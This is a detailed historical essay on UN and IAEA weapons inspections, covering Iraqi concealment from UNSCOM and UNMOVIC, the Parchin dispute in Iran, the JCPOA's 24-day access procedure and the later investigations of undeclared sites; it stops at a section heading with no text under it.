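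The largest act of disarmament in these months began when Iraq declared the Al Samoud 2 missile. In tests the missile had reached 183 kilometres, beyond the 150 that the Council allowed. UNMOVIC ruled it illegal and supervised the destruction of 72 of the missiles before leaving Iraq.

From the end of January Iraq also tried harder to account for its old weapons. It dug up the remains of R-400 bombs, built to carry biological agents, at the place where it said it had destroyed 157 of them. This and earlier UNSCOM excavations accounted for 128 bombs. The remains supported Iraq's story but could not show how much agent it had produced or destroyed. Some of the missing evidence may no longer have existed, and in that case Iraq could not have satisfied the inspectors quickly even if it had wanted to. According to UN News' *After briefing by inspectors, Security Council plans to consult on Iraq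 Wednesday* (2003), a delegate speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, noted that inspectors had needed more than two years in South Africa, which had cooperated fully.

The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, the day before the war began. They had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes, but their list of unaccounted-for items was no shorter than when they arrived. Blix told the Council in June that nobody should conclude that a weapon existed merely because it was unaccounted for, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

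## What Iraq was protecting

After the invasion of March 2003, American-led investigators could search any building in Iraq, read captured files and question the officials who had dealt with the inspectors. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. For most of the next twelve years, then, Iraqi guards were obstructing a search for weapons that no longer existed. At first they were mainly protecting the records and materials of the old programmes, and later, increasingly, the security services that kept Saddam Hussein in power. Iraq's complaint about spies also had a good deal of truth in it.

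### Spying through UNSCOM

Iraq accused UNSCOM's American inspectors of espionage when it expelled them on 13 November 1997, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UNSCOM* (1997). On 8 January 1999, about three weeks after the air strikes on Iraq, The New York Times and The Washington Post both reported that American officials had confirmed the core of the accusation, that the United States had collected intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM and had used a UN team to plant spying devices there.

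UNSCOM had few means of its own for finding out how Iraq's security services hid documents, so it could hardly have avoided working with intelligence services. Keiger (2006), in *Iraq post-1991*, compares UNSCOM with the Allied commission that tried to disarm Germany in the 1920s. Neither body had its own intelligence service, which made it easier for the inspected government to challenge the inspectors' impartiality.

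The men who hid the papers also guarded Saddam, so anyone who learned how they communicated and who gave them orders would have a better chance of finding both the papers and him. He had good reason to worry. In September 1996 The Washington Post reported that a CIA operation against him had cost $100 million.

UNSCOM's former leaders gave different accounts. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. Ekeus told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States had pressed for information on Iraq's security services and on Saddam's movements, which went beyond disarmament. Scott Ritter, who had led many of the searches for the concealment system, accused Washington of using UNSCOM for its own purposes. It is still disputed how much UNSCOM's leaders knew, and whether American planners used information from inspections to choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes.

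Iraq knew more about UNSCOM's ties to foreign intelligence than it could say in public, because it was spying on the inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the invasion, reported that Iraqi intelligence had bugged inspectors' hotel rooms and intercepted their telephone calls. Saddam had also ordered the intelligence services to recruit inspectors, preferably Americans. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, writes that Iraq obtained copies of supposedly secure faxes between Baghdad, New York and Vienna. As a result, Iraq knew by early 1998 that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israel on intelligence.

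This was a good argument for limiting what inspectors could collect and pass on, but it did not give Iraq a right to close buildings. Blix accepted much of it when he promised that UNMOVIC would not eavesdrop. It also means that an Iraqi officer who kept an UNSCOM team out of a Special Republican Guard barracks in 1997 might have been doing an ordinary bodyguard's job.

### Weapons, materials and documents

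The United States created the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003 because, according to the CIA, separate military and CIA teams were making no progress. Two former inspectors, David Kay and then Charles Duelfer, led its search. Its final report, published in 2004, relies heavily on interviews with prisoners, who had reasons to blame one another and to please their captors. But captured documents and searches of the country support its main findings.

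In April 1991 Iraq declared only some of its chemical weapons and missiles and hid its biological and nuclear programmes entirely. Its leaders expected sanctions to last no more than three years and thought they could wait out the inspections. The inspectors were more thorough than Iraq had expected. In July, according to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam ordered Hussein Kamel to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons.

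The Security Council had required Iraq to destroy its weapons under supervision so that inspectors could count them. By destroying most of them unsupervised, Iraq also destroyed most of the proof that they were gone. Amir al-Saadi, one of Saddam's advisers, later thought the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait. In UNSCOM's *Letter Dated 20 November 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), Butler was still asking for the inventory diaries that should have recorded the destruction of missile propellant. Iraq had told him that Tariq Aziz gave the orders to destroy the weapons, and Butler replied that an order of such importance would have been in writing.

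Iraq kept its technical documents for four more years. In the spring of 1991 Kamel had told every weapons establishment to hand them to the security services. Officers shuttled some of the nuclear papers between Baghdad and western Iraq in a railway wagon. The collection later went to the house of a Special Republican Guard officer in Baghdad, and then to a safe house near the Republican Palace. Another Guard team drove aluminium and special steel, bought for uranium centrifuges, from place to place outside Baghdad.

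When Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, Guard officers took the documents to a farm west of Baghdad and spent nearly two days burning them. They had destroyed about a quarter when someone had the idea of blaming Kamel, so they drove the rest to his chicken farm by night. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam's son Qusay had helped to run the concealment, so Iraq's claim that Kamel had acted alone was false.

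Kamel met Ekeus in Amman on 22 August 1995. According to UNSCOM's note of the interview, he said he had ordered all the banned weapons destroyed, and Iraq had kept blueprints and other technical records. The note became public only weeks before the 2003 invasion, and until then Kamel's defection was famous mainly as proof of how much Iraq could hide.

Kamel's flight also led Iraq to reveal much that he had not yet told anyone. Within days, Hossam Amin, who ran the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, wrote an internal report on Kamel that included matters Iraq had never declared. According to Koblentz, the report overstated how much enriched uranium Iraq had left undeclared, perhaps because Amin knew little about nuclear work. If so, the official responsible for Iraq's declarations did not fully know what Iraq was hiding.

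By 2003 Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. It still had old chemical shells from the 1980s, and American forces recovered almost 5,000 of them between 2004 and 2011. Iraq had probably lost track of many of these shells. Inspectors had disabled some equipment for making solid missile fuel in 1992, and Iraq's military industry had since repaired it. Iraq had also kept some papers, including financial records that an intelligence officer held in a lockbox. Officials thought these records were too awkward to declare, but didn't want to burn them because they were valuable.

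The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam meant to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. The evidence for this is weaker. Several officials said he had this intention, but Aziz told investigators that Saddam had never formally stated it, and Jafar Dhia Jafar, a senior nuclear scientist, said he had never heard Saddam say it explicitly. Even if Saddam did intend to rearm later, inspectors would not have found evidence of that intention in a building.

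### Protecting the president

Koblentz studied captured Iraqi records and interviewed former inspectors. He argues that Iraq obstructed UNSCOM in the late 1990s mainly to shield its security services from the inspectors' searches for concealed evidence. His sources include a recording of Saddam and his commanders discussing inspections, probably from 13 June 1996, the day after the Security Council passed Resolution 1060.

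The Iraq Survey Group's interviews support him. Two senior officers of the Special Security Organization said that Qusay had told its staff to hide certain papers whenever inspectors came, including war plans, staff rosters, financial data, Saddam's orders and anything about his family. Officers took the papers home and brought them back after the inspectors left. An inspector who saw an officer carrying a box to his car would reasonably have suspected that it held missile files, even if it held only staff rosters.

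Other scholars prefer the theory of deterrence by doubt, in which Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. According to CBS News, he told the Americans something like this after his capture. He said he had kept his disarmament secret from Iran but assumed that the CIA was good enough to discover it and that Washington would then lift the sanctions. This may well explain why he did so little to reveal his weakness. It does not explain why Iraq denied having weapons so forcefully and so often, or why its refusals in 1996 and 1997 were so concentrated at the sites of a few security organisations. Koblentz's account explains the choice of sites better.

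But his account does not fit every case. In July 1998 an inspector at air force headquarters found the document listing Iraq's use of chemical bombs in the 1980s. Amin said the brigadier in charge had had more than an hour to hide it while the inspectors waited at the entrance, and that a court had sent him to prison for his laziness. The document did not threaten Saddam's life, but Iraqi leaders feared that Iran would use it to sue for compensation for the people Iraqi gas had killed and injured. Aziz nonetheless told the Iraq Survey Group that withholding it had been "a matter of our national security".

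Iraq had told UNSCOM that its wartime use of chemical weapons was outside the inspectors' mandate. Butler answered that he could not work out how many weapons were left without knowing how many Iraq had used. He was right, and the Council had demanded the document. Saddam responded to its discovery by setting up a committee to purge the weapons establishments of similar records.

### The cheater's dilemma

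*Cheater's Dilemma*, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020), gives a second explanation, in which embarrassing documents of this kind are central. Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when a new admission would make sanctions less likely to end and continued denial would keep them in place. Each admission proved that an earlier declaration had been false, which gave inspectors reason to ask what else was missing.

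*Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a lecture at Oxford, draws on captured records and the private archives of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. It recounts that in 1991 Iraq's weapons scientists advised their government to disclose its programmes fully, since it could not hide work that involved thousands of employees. Kamel overruled them and decided to admit only what he thought outsiders already knew.

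The argument came up again in 1995, when inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Aziz wanted to admit it. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons in its chemical declarations, so admitting the programme would reopen every file. They compromised by admitting that Iraq had made the agents but denying that it had ever put them into weapons, which hardly anyone could have believed.

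The biological programme also had close links to the security services, and Iraq had tested weapons on political prisoners. Officials discussing what to disclose said they wanted to avoid trials like those at Nuremberg. An honest account of the weapons would have named the men who guarded Saddam and described their crimes, so Iraq could hardly disclose the violation without endangering the regime.

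By the time Iraq tried to be more open, its earlier conduct had ruined its credibility. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a blog post that quotes Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections, gives the example of a filament-winding machine that Iraq had not declared and the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Admitting to it would only have raised new questions. Jafar wrote that "one cover-up led to another, and another, which became a stressful exercise".

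The promise of sanctions relief was also unreliable. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a scholarly chapter, rates how credible it was in each episode that Iraq would gain anything from concessions. Iraq made concessions in the episodes of 1991, 1991–93 and 1995, when the rating was medium or high, and refused in 1994 and 1996–98, when it was low. In 2002 Iraq readmitted inspectors despite a low rating, but by then the threat against it had grown. The ratings are one scholar's judgements about a handful of episodes, so the pattern is suggestive at best. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq largely stopped trying after Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that sanctions would stay whatever it did.

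Saddam also had trouble getting people to obey him. Braut-Hegghammer found that in early 2003 senior officials spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate and assuring them that the order was genuine. Some staff still hid documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens. A few hoped to sell them, and others were waiting for the government to fall. The scientist who had papers on laser enrichment at home may therefore have been disobeying officials rather than hiding the papers for them, as Blix suspected.

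Braut-Hegghammer gives less weight to protecting the president than Koblentz does. In early 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in the newspapers to answer American and British accusations. They decided against it because publication would expose former suppliers, spread information that non-proliferation treaties restrict, and reveal military details about missiles. In the records she saw, nobody objected that it would expose a current programme. The explanations are compatible, since Koblentz's better accounts for which buildings Iraq closed and Braut-Hegghammer's for which facts it withheld.

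### What the refusals protected

From 1991 to August 1995, Iraq's refusals mostly protected violations. The convoy of June 1991 was carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and the papers in the car park that September described a bomb. The case of the Ministry of Agriculture is less clear. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the main collection of weapons documents moved between security hiding places and never passed through the ministry. Some missile files may still have been there in July 1992, but no later evidence shows that UNSCOM's information was right.

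From 1996 to 1998 the refusals mainly protected the regime's safety, but they also protected records that Iraq had a legal duty to produce. Iraq had no significant stock of banned weapons left to hide. Its security services did have real secrets, which foreign governments were trying to learn, and some of the same officers looked after both the security papers and the withheld records. The Iraq Survey Group thought that the breakdown of 1998 would probably have happened whether or not Iraq still had banned weapons. That judgment fits the presidential sites well, since Saddam was especially sensitive about them.

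Iraq did not refuse anything outright in 2002 and 2003, but its intelligence officers followed the inspectors closely. Special Security Organization men went along partly to warn Saddam's guards when a team was approaching a palace. Iraqi intelligence also organised the demonstrations at inspection sites, as Blix had suspected. These measures were mostly meant to protect the regime. Iraq's remaining violations, such as its missile work, did not depend on keeping inspectors out of buildings.

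### How obstruction became evidence

Outside governments had formed their view of Iraq's motives long before. In October 1991, after the discovery of the nuclear programme, the CIA judged that Iraq was defying the Council more to preserve its future options than to hide what it had done. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this conclusion was sensible at the time, but that nobody seriously reconsidered it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

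On 17 September 2002, the day after Iraq offered to readmit inspectors without conditions, the White House (2002) published a timeline of past obstruction under the heading "We've heard 'unconditional' before". The timeline was a fair warning about access, since Iraq had broken many similar promises. But the same history was also used as evidence about weapons. VOA's *The United Nations Report* (2003), an editorial from the US government's international broadcaster, went straight from a decade of Iraqi lies to asking where the VX nerve agent was, which assumed that some was left.

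Kamel's defection had a similar effect. Brookings' *Escaping the Inspections Trap* argued that UNSCOM would have declared Iraq essentially disarmed in 1995 if he had not revealed the biological programme, and that Iraq could therefore defeat the new inspectors too. UNSCOM had missed a great deal by 1995, but it was mainly the history of a programme, along with documents and materials, and Kamel himself had said that the weapons were gone.

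Iraq's attempts to look innocent could also count against it. Before the inspectors returned, officials banned any mention of nerve gas in communications so that nothing could be mistaken for a violation. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the Security Council an intercepted conversation as proof of concealment. In it, one Republican Guard officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. A later Pentagon study concluded that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the conversation, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*.

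The CIA came to a similar conclusion about its own work in a secret review of January 2006. The National Security Archive (2012), a research library in Washington, spent almost six years getting the review released. In it, the CIA faulted its analysts for failing to consider how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship". In passages that Time reproduced, the agency said that "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" had seemed to confirm that Iraq was hiding weapons. The obvious example is the huge archive from the chicken farm. When Iraq handed it over, many people concluded that there must be another.

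A better reading of the evidence might not have prevented the invasion. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who think the Bush administration went to war mainly out of fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, the weapons mattered less to the decision than to the public case for it. But Braut-Hegghammer notes that governments across Europe and the Middle East also believed Iraq might have weapons or be working on them. Several opposed the war, so a wish to invade cannot explain why those governments made the same mistake.

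## The Parchin military complex in Iran, 2004 to 2015

In 2004, as the Iraq Survey Group was finishing its work, the IAEA began asking Iran about possible work on nuclear weapons. It wanted to see several places, including Parchin, a military complex about 30 kilometres south-east of Tehran. Inspectors went there twice in 2005 and found nothing suspicious. In early 2012 they asked to enter a building they had not visited, and Iran refused for more than three and a half years. Iran renovated the building during that time, and the head of the IAEA found it empty when he was let in.

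### The visits of 2005

Iran develops and makes ammunition, rockets and high explosives in hundreds of buildings at Parchin, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Should Grant the IAEA Further Access to Parchin* (2005). The IAEA had identified four areas of interest there. In January 2005 Iran let inspectors choose one of the four areas and asked them to visit only a small number of buildings. The inspectors chose five buildings, moved freely around them and took environmental samples, which showed no nuclear material.

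In late February Iran told the IAEA that another visit had "no justification". It relented that autumn, when it was trying to avoid being reported to the Security Council, according to Dawn's *UN inspectors visit Iranian site* (2005). Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's inspections, went to Parchin on 1 November with two inspectors. They got into every building they had asked to enter and saw nothing unusual, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). The samples they took were also clean.

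The results were good evidence about the buildings that inspectors entered but weak evidence about the rest of the complex. Gareth Porter, an American journalist, argued in an OpEdNews article that Iran would never have let the IAEA sample wherever it liked if it had tested weapons components at Parchin. This argument has some force, because Iran could not be sure which area the inspectors would choose. But in January they could choose only one area of four, and Iran may have expected them to miss the relevant one or relied on an earlier clean-up.

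### The chamber

In November 2011 the IAEA sent its Board an annex on possible weapons work in Iran. The annex included a claim by member states that Iran had installed a large steel cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and then built a building around it. Open Briefing's *Recent nuclear developments at PMC Iran* gives its size as 18.8 by 4.6 metres. The cylinder was supposedly a chamber for containing the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive, enough for a *hydrodynamic test*. In such a test, explosives crush a dummy bomb core while fast instruments record whether it collapses evenly.

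The design resembled one published by a foreign explosives expert, whom news reports identified as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist. Iran confirmed that the expert had been in the country between 1996 and 2001 but said he had worked on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds made with explosives. According to *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (Porter, 2011), Danilenko denied any part in building a chamber.

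The IAEA (2011) judged its information on Iranian weapons work to be "overall, credible". It had more than a thousand pages of documents from one state and material from over ten others, and it had interviewed people involved. The judgement covered the evidence as a whole and did not establish how strong the case for the chamber was.

### The refusal of 2012

IAEA officials asked to visit Parchin during talks in Tehran at the end of January 2012 and again on 20 and 21 February. The IAEA (2012) announced that Iran refused both times. In diplomatic notes reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications dated 18 March 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013), Iran said the IAEA had agreed in mid-February to set Parchin aside until after the Board's March meeting, then asked to visit anyway on its Director General's instructions. The Express Tribune reported that the IAEA mentioned no such agreement.

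Iran mainly argued that Parchin was a conventional military site that inspectors had already visited twice. It said that visits to such a site took time to arrange and that it could not keep allowing them. Iran would allow one more if the IAEA first combined its related questions and agreed on a procedure for settling them. Meanwhile, it offered access related to two other topics, detonators and the initiation of explosives. The two earlier visits were a poor reason to refuse another, because inspectors had never seen the building in question.

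Iran also feared that the questions would never stop. It wanted to take the topics in a fixed order and close each one permanently after the agreed steps, according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The IAEA replied that the topics were linked and that new evidence might raise new questions. Iran had reason to want an end point, since a state gains little by answering questions if the investigation never ends. But permanent closure would have prevented the IAEA from reopening a topic even if it later learned that an answer was false. The two sides might have agreed to reopen a topic only if new evidence appeared, but ten rounds of talks up to May 2013 produced no agreement.

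Iranian media said in May 2012 that the IAEA had not given good enough reasons to visit Parchin, according to Dawn's *Iran not ready for visit to suspect nuclear site* (2012). Iran called the documents behind the allegations forgeries and wanted to see them. This request was reasonable because Iran had to answer the allegations, and in 2009 the previous IAEA Director General had urged the states that supplied documents to let him share more with Iran. Those states had a reason to withhold the documents, because Iran could use them to identify the states' sources.

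Iran also had reason to worry that an inspector's notes on its rocket factories might leak. It complained that the Institute for Science and International Security published the IAEA's restricted reports at almost the same time as the Board received them. But the leaked documents were reports to member governments, and the IAEA could have left details of the buildings out of them.

The legal position was less favourable to Iran. Its notes said that it owed no access beyond its 1974 safeguards agreement, and it had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006. But in June 2010 the Security Council's *Resolution 1929 (2010)* had ordered Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to all the sites it requested. Iran called the resolution illegal, although the Council had acted under Chapter VII, as it had with Iraq. In September 2012 the IAEA's Board also declared Iran's cooperation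 "essential and urgent", the safeguards agreement's wording for its reserve power. The IAEA never asked for a special inspection, perhaps because it could only have returned to the Council if Iran had refused.

### What the satellites saw

From February 2005 to January 2012, satellite images showed virtually no activity at or near the building, the IAEA reported. After the request, a great deal happened there. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) lists what the images appeared to show:

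- Workers covered the main building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of the roof.
- Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building.
- Five other buildings or structures came down.
- Earth-moving crews scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area.

Iran said trucks had been moving soil for a new road because a dam had flooded the old one. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector who wrote the SIPRI essay, partly agreed. He could see only one small outbuilding missing, probably a garage that had stood in the way of the road. He thought the pink covering over the main building looked like ordinary foam insulation. Crews had bulldozed about 25 hectares nearby but had left the ground just west of the building largely untouched, which he thought made no sense as a clean-up.

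Kelley's points weaken the case that Iran cleaned up outdoors, but they matter less for the building's interior, where inspectors would take their samples. He accepted that the refurbishment might include attempts to clean the interior. A road also does not explain the new walls and roof. The work followed seven quiet years, and its timing strongly suggests that the IAEA's request helped prompt it, though Iran might have wanted to remove secrets about conventional weapons. In a later essay, Kelley suggested that Iran was testing how well the IAEA could analyse intelligence, which would mean that Iran was deliberately creating suspicion about a building it said was innocent.

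Some of the activity was probably innocent. In August 2015 the IAEA reported signs of a new extension to another building at the location, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA*. After seeing the extension, its officials said it did not concern them.

### The 2015 arrangement

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded a nuclear deal with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. It limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The same day, Iran and the IAEA signed a "road-map" for settling the questions about past weapons work by the end of the year, with a separate, confidential arrangement for Parchin. Officials' statements and press reports give the following sequence:

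1. Iranian technicians filmed the location under the IAEA's direction.
2. The IAEA told them where to take samples.
3. The technicians wiped the surfaces, again on camera.
4. Iran handed over the samples, and the IAEA took them to Vienna for analysis.
5. On 20 September Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, visited with his head of inspections, Tero Varjoranta.

Iran's nuclear spokesman said Iranian experts had done the sampling "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", according to The Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site*. Amano, in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, confirmed that Iranians had taken the samples but said the IAEA had monitored the process and could vouch for them. Officials had earlier said the IAEA could check such work in real time with satellites and location technology. Heinonen, who had by then left the IAEA,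 noted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* that outsiders did not know whether inspectors had watched live or received recordings afterwards.

An inspector watching live can tell a technician to wipe behind a pipe or keep his hands in view. With a recording, someone could edit the film or switch the cloths before inspectors see it, although seals and location data would make this harder. Rauf's defence of Iranian sampling for the Arms Control Association does not cover these events, because he assumed that inspectors would be present.

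The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015) reproduces Amano's report to the Board, which says that this was the IAEA's first visit to the location and that the building had recently been renovated and contained no equipment. The final assessment adds that the two men saw a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

### The final assessment

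The IAEA published its conclusions on 2 December 2015. It had established that the cylinder was not in the building on 20 September, but the evidence on whether it had ever been there was less conclusive. In October, Iran had disputed the IAEA's satellite images with its own aerial photograph. The IAEA then obtained new images from several sources, which supported the earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000. It did not state as fact that Iran had installed an explosives chamber.

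Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained no explosive compounds or ingredients that would have pointed to long-term storage, and the IAEA concluded that its information did not support Iran's explanation. This counts against Iran, but less than it would have before 2012. If Iran was telling the truth, the new walls and thorough wash during its renovation may have removed the residue that would have best supported its account.

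The IAEA reported in a footnote two particles of natural (unenriched) uranium that appeared to have been chemically altered by people. It said that two particles were too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material. It also judged that Iran's work at the location since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

The IAEA reached firmer conclusions about Iran's programme as a whole. It found that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and certain technical skills, and the IAEA had no credible sign of any such work after 2009. On 15 December the Board closed its consideration of the subject. The IAEA had not needed the Parchin building to reach these findings,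 because it had other documents, procurement records and interviews, but the question of the chamber remained unresolved.

### The argument over the samples and the chamber

The deal's critics thought the IAEA had settled for too little. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Revisiting Parchin* that political pressure and fear of derailing the deal had led the agency to accept inadequate sampling rules, which also made it harder for inspectors to return. They thought the particles suggested undeclared uranium, which might breach Iran's safeguards agreement. They wanted interviews with key people and access to related sites.

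Heinonen made a narrower complaint in *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. He said that the IAEA would normally request new samples after an inconclusive result, but that its next reports mentioned no such request. This criticism is more persuasive. The two particles could have come from a weapons test or been carried in on someone's shoes, and a second round of sampling was the obvious way to find out more.

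In *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, Kelley (2016) doubted that the chamber had ever existed. He estimated that it would have weighed about 200 tonnes, with another 700 tonnes of reinforced concrete around part of it. Few countries could build such a vessel, and he did not think that Iran could have designed and installed one by 2000 if Danilenko was still working on the design in 1999. To remove it, workers would have had to break up the concrete, cut the steel and load it all onto trucks. Satellites passed overhead several times a day, but nobody had reported seeing this work.

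He also thought the chamber made little sense for weapons work. Such tests are usually easier in the open or in a tunnel, and Parchin had tunnels about five kilometres away. He suspected that the intelligence came from a book about a project in Russia, and compared it with the false claims in 2003 about Iraq's mobile biological laboratories.

Kelley's argument about removal is strong for the period after 2012, when the building was under international scrutiny, but weaker for 2004. The IAEA had information that the building was in use until late 2003, when senior officials halted the weapons programme, and that staff then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. The quiet period in the satellite record did not begin until February 2005, so Iran may have had about a year to remove the chamber. However, in August 2012 the IAEA still described the building as housing the chamber, so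 it evidently did not believe Iran had removed it.

The dispute over Marivan, where the IAEA said Iran had tested explosives in 2003, also supports some of Kelley's doubts. Iran had offered to take inspectors to the Marivan region, near the Iraqi border, but the IAEA had declined. Kelley took this as a sign that the agency did not trust its own information. In 2015 the IAEA maintained its allegation but corrected the location, saying that the test had taken place at a location called "Marivan" and not in the Marivan region.

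Later evidence suggests that the chamber existed. In 2018 Israel took a large archive of nuclear records from a warehouse in Tehran, and researchers who studied it published photographs that they said showed the chamber at Parchin. Iran dismissed the archive as a fabrication.

### What a clean-up removes

Like Rauf, Porter thought that no clean-up could remove every trace of nuclear material, and he quoted Stephan Vogt, head of the IAEA's environmental sample laboratory, to that effect. The best evidence for this comes from the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran.

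In February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but had never tested them with nuclear material. Inspectors saw part of the premises in March and the rest in May, but Iran did not let them take samples until August. By then workers had altered the premises considerably. Iran said they were turning a storage building into a laboratory. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

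The particles proved that Iran's declaration was incomplete, but their origin was not immediately clear. Some were highly enriched, and Iran said they had come into the country on second-hand centrifuge parts. In November 2005 the IAEA was still trying to establish where the particles had come from. The discovery also depended on inspectors wiping the right surfaces, and renovators can throw away some surfaces and seal others behind plaster.

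More basically, Kalaye Electric is a poor guide to Parchin because its workers had used uranium, which a hydrodynamic test does not need. Other dense materials can stand in for the core, and Heinonen mentioned tungsten as one possibility. An IAEA laboratory can look for tungsten, but tungsten has many innocent uses and would probably not be suspicious in a munitions complex. Vogt's remark therefore does not rule out a successful clean-up at Parchin. The nearly clean samples make extensive work with uranium in the building less likely, but they are little help in judging whether tests were done without it.

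### The 24-day clock

The negotiators of the nuclear deal did not want another Parchin. The deal therefore set a timetable for disputes about undeclared places. The IAEA first had to tell Iran why it was concerned and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access in writing, with its reasons, and the clock started:

| Days after the request | What had to happen | Who decided |
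|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | Iran admitted the inspectors or offered another way to settle the concern | Iran and the IAEA, by agreement |
| 15 to 21 | The Joint Commission, the deal's supervisory body, consulted and advised on what Iran must do | Its members, by consensus or by five votes out of eight |
| 22 to 24 | Iran carried out the necessary measures | Iran had to comply |

The eight members were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The four Western governments and the EU could outvote the other three, so neither Iran nor a friendly power could block a decision. This was the strongest part of the procedure. The deal did not exempt military sites, although it said that requests for access must not aim to interfere with military activities.

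The whole process could take longer than 24 days because the deal set no deadline for Iran's initial explanation, so a dispute could begin well before the formal request. The commission could also choose a measure short of a visit. If Iran defied the commission, the other parties could start a further dispute procedure of about five weeks and then take the matter to the Security Council. UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

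Critics thought that 24 days gave Iran far too much time. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, compared it to giving a drug dealer advance warning of a search. Heinonen argued that Iran could move small equipment out overnight and spend the remaining weeks refitting the rooms. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, replied that work with uranium would leave traces that lasted much longer than 24 days. Supporters of the deal cited Kalaye Electric, where uranium traces had survived a six-month delay and a renovation.

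Moniz was probably right about enrichment plants and other places where people handle uranium. Heinonen had the better argument about small workshops for detonators or computer modelling. The deal also banned some weapons work that needs no nuclear material, and the procedure covered this work too, with the same 24 days. (How long a delay inspectors can tolerate for each kind of evidence is a wider question.)

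Comparing the deal's 24-day timetable with immediate entry was also a little unfair. Under the Additional Protocol, which Iran agreed to apply again, the IAEA could request access with 24 hours' notice, and the deal left that right intact. But the protocol has no deadline for resolving a refusal. At Parchin, about 1,300 days passed between the IAEA's request in February 2012 and Amano's visit, more than fifty times as long as the deal allowed. Iran could still have stripped the building in 24 days, but it would have had to work much faster and under much closer scrutiny.

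### Parchin since 2015

The IAEA later turned to other sites, including the undeclared locations it investigated from 2019. Israel has attacked Taleghan 2, a building at Parchin that researchers associate with past nuclear weapons experiments, at least twice since 2024. Crissy (2026), in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site*, dated the strikes to October 2024 and March 2026 and reported in July that Iran had made extensive repairs. By mid-September Iran was adding more blast protection, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*, though the images cannot show what Iran plans to do inside.

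## Undeclared locations in Iran, 2019 to 2026

The IAEA's Board closed its consideration of Iran's past weapons work in December 2015. By 2019 the IAEA was asking about it again, partly because of the archive Israel had taken from Tehran. The new questions concerned four *undeclared locations*, places where inspectors suspect or find nuclear material or activity that the state never reported. On 12 June 2025 they led to a *non-compliance finding*, a formal decision by the Board that a state has breached its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. Since then Iran has kept inspectors out of most of its declared facilities, a separate dispute with a different justification.

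The IAEA reported its conclusions on the four locations on 31 May 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) go through these conclusions location by location in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. They wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, but they mostly relay the IAEA's own assessment. Iran replied within three days in a long note, which the IAEA published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

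### Turquzabad

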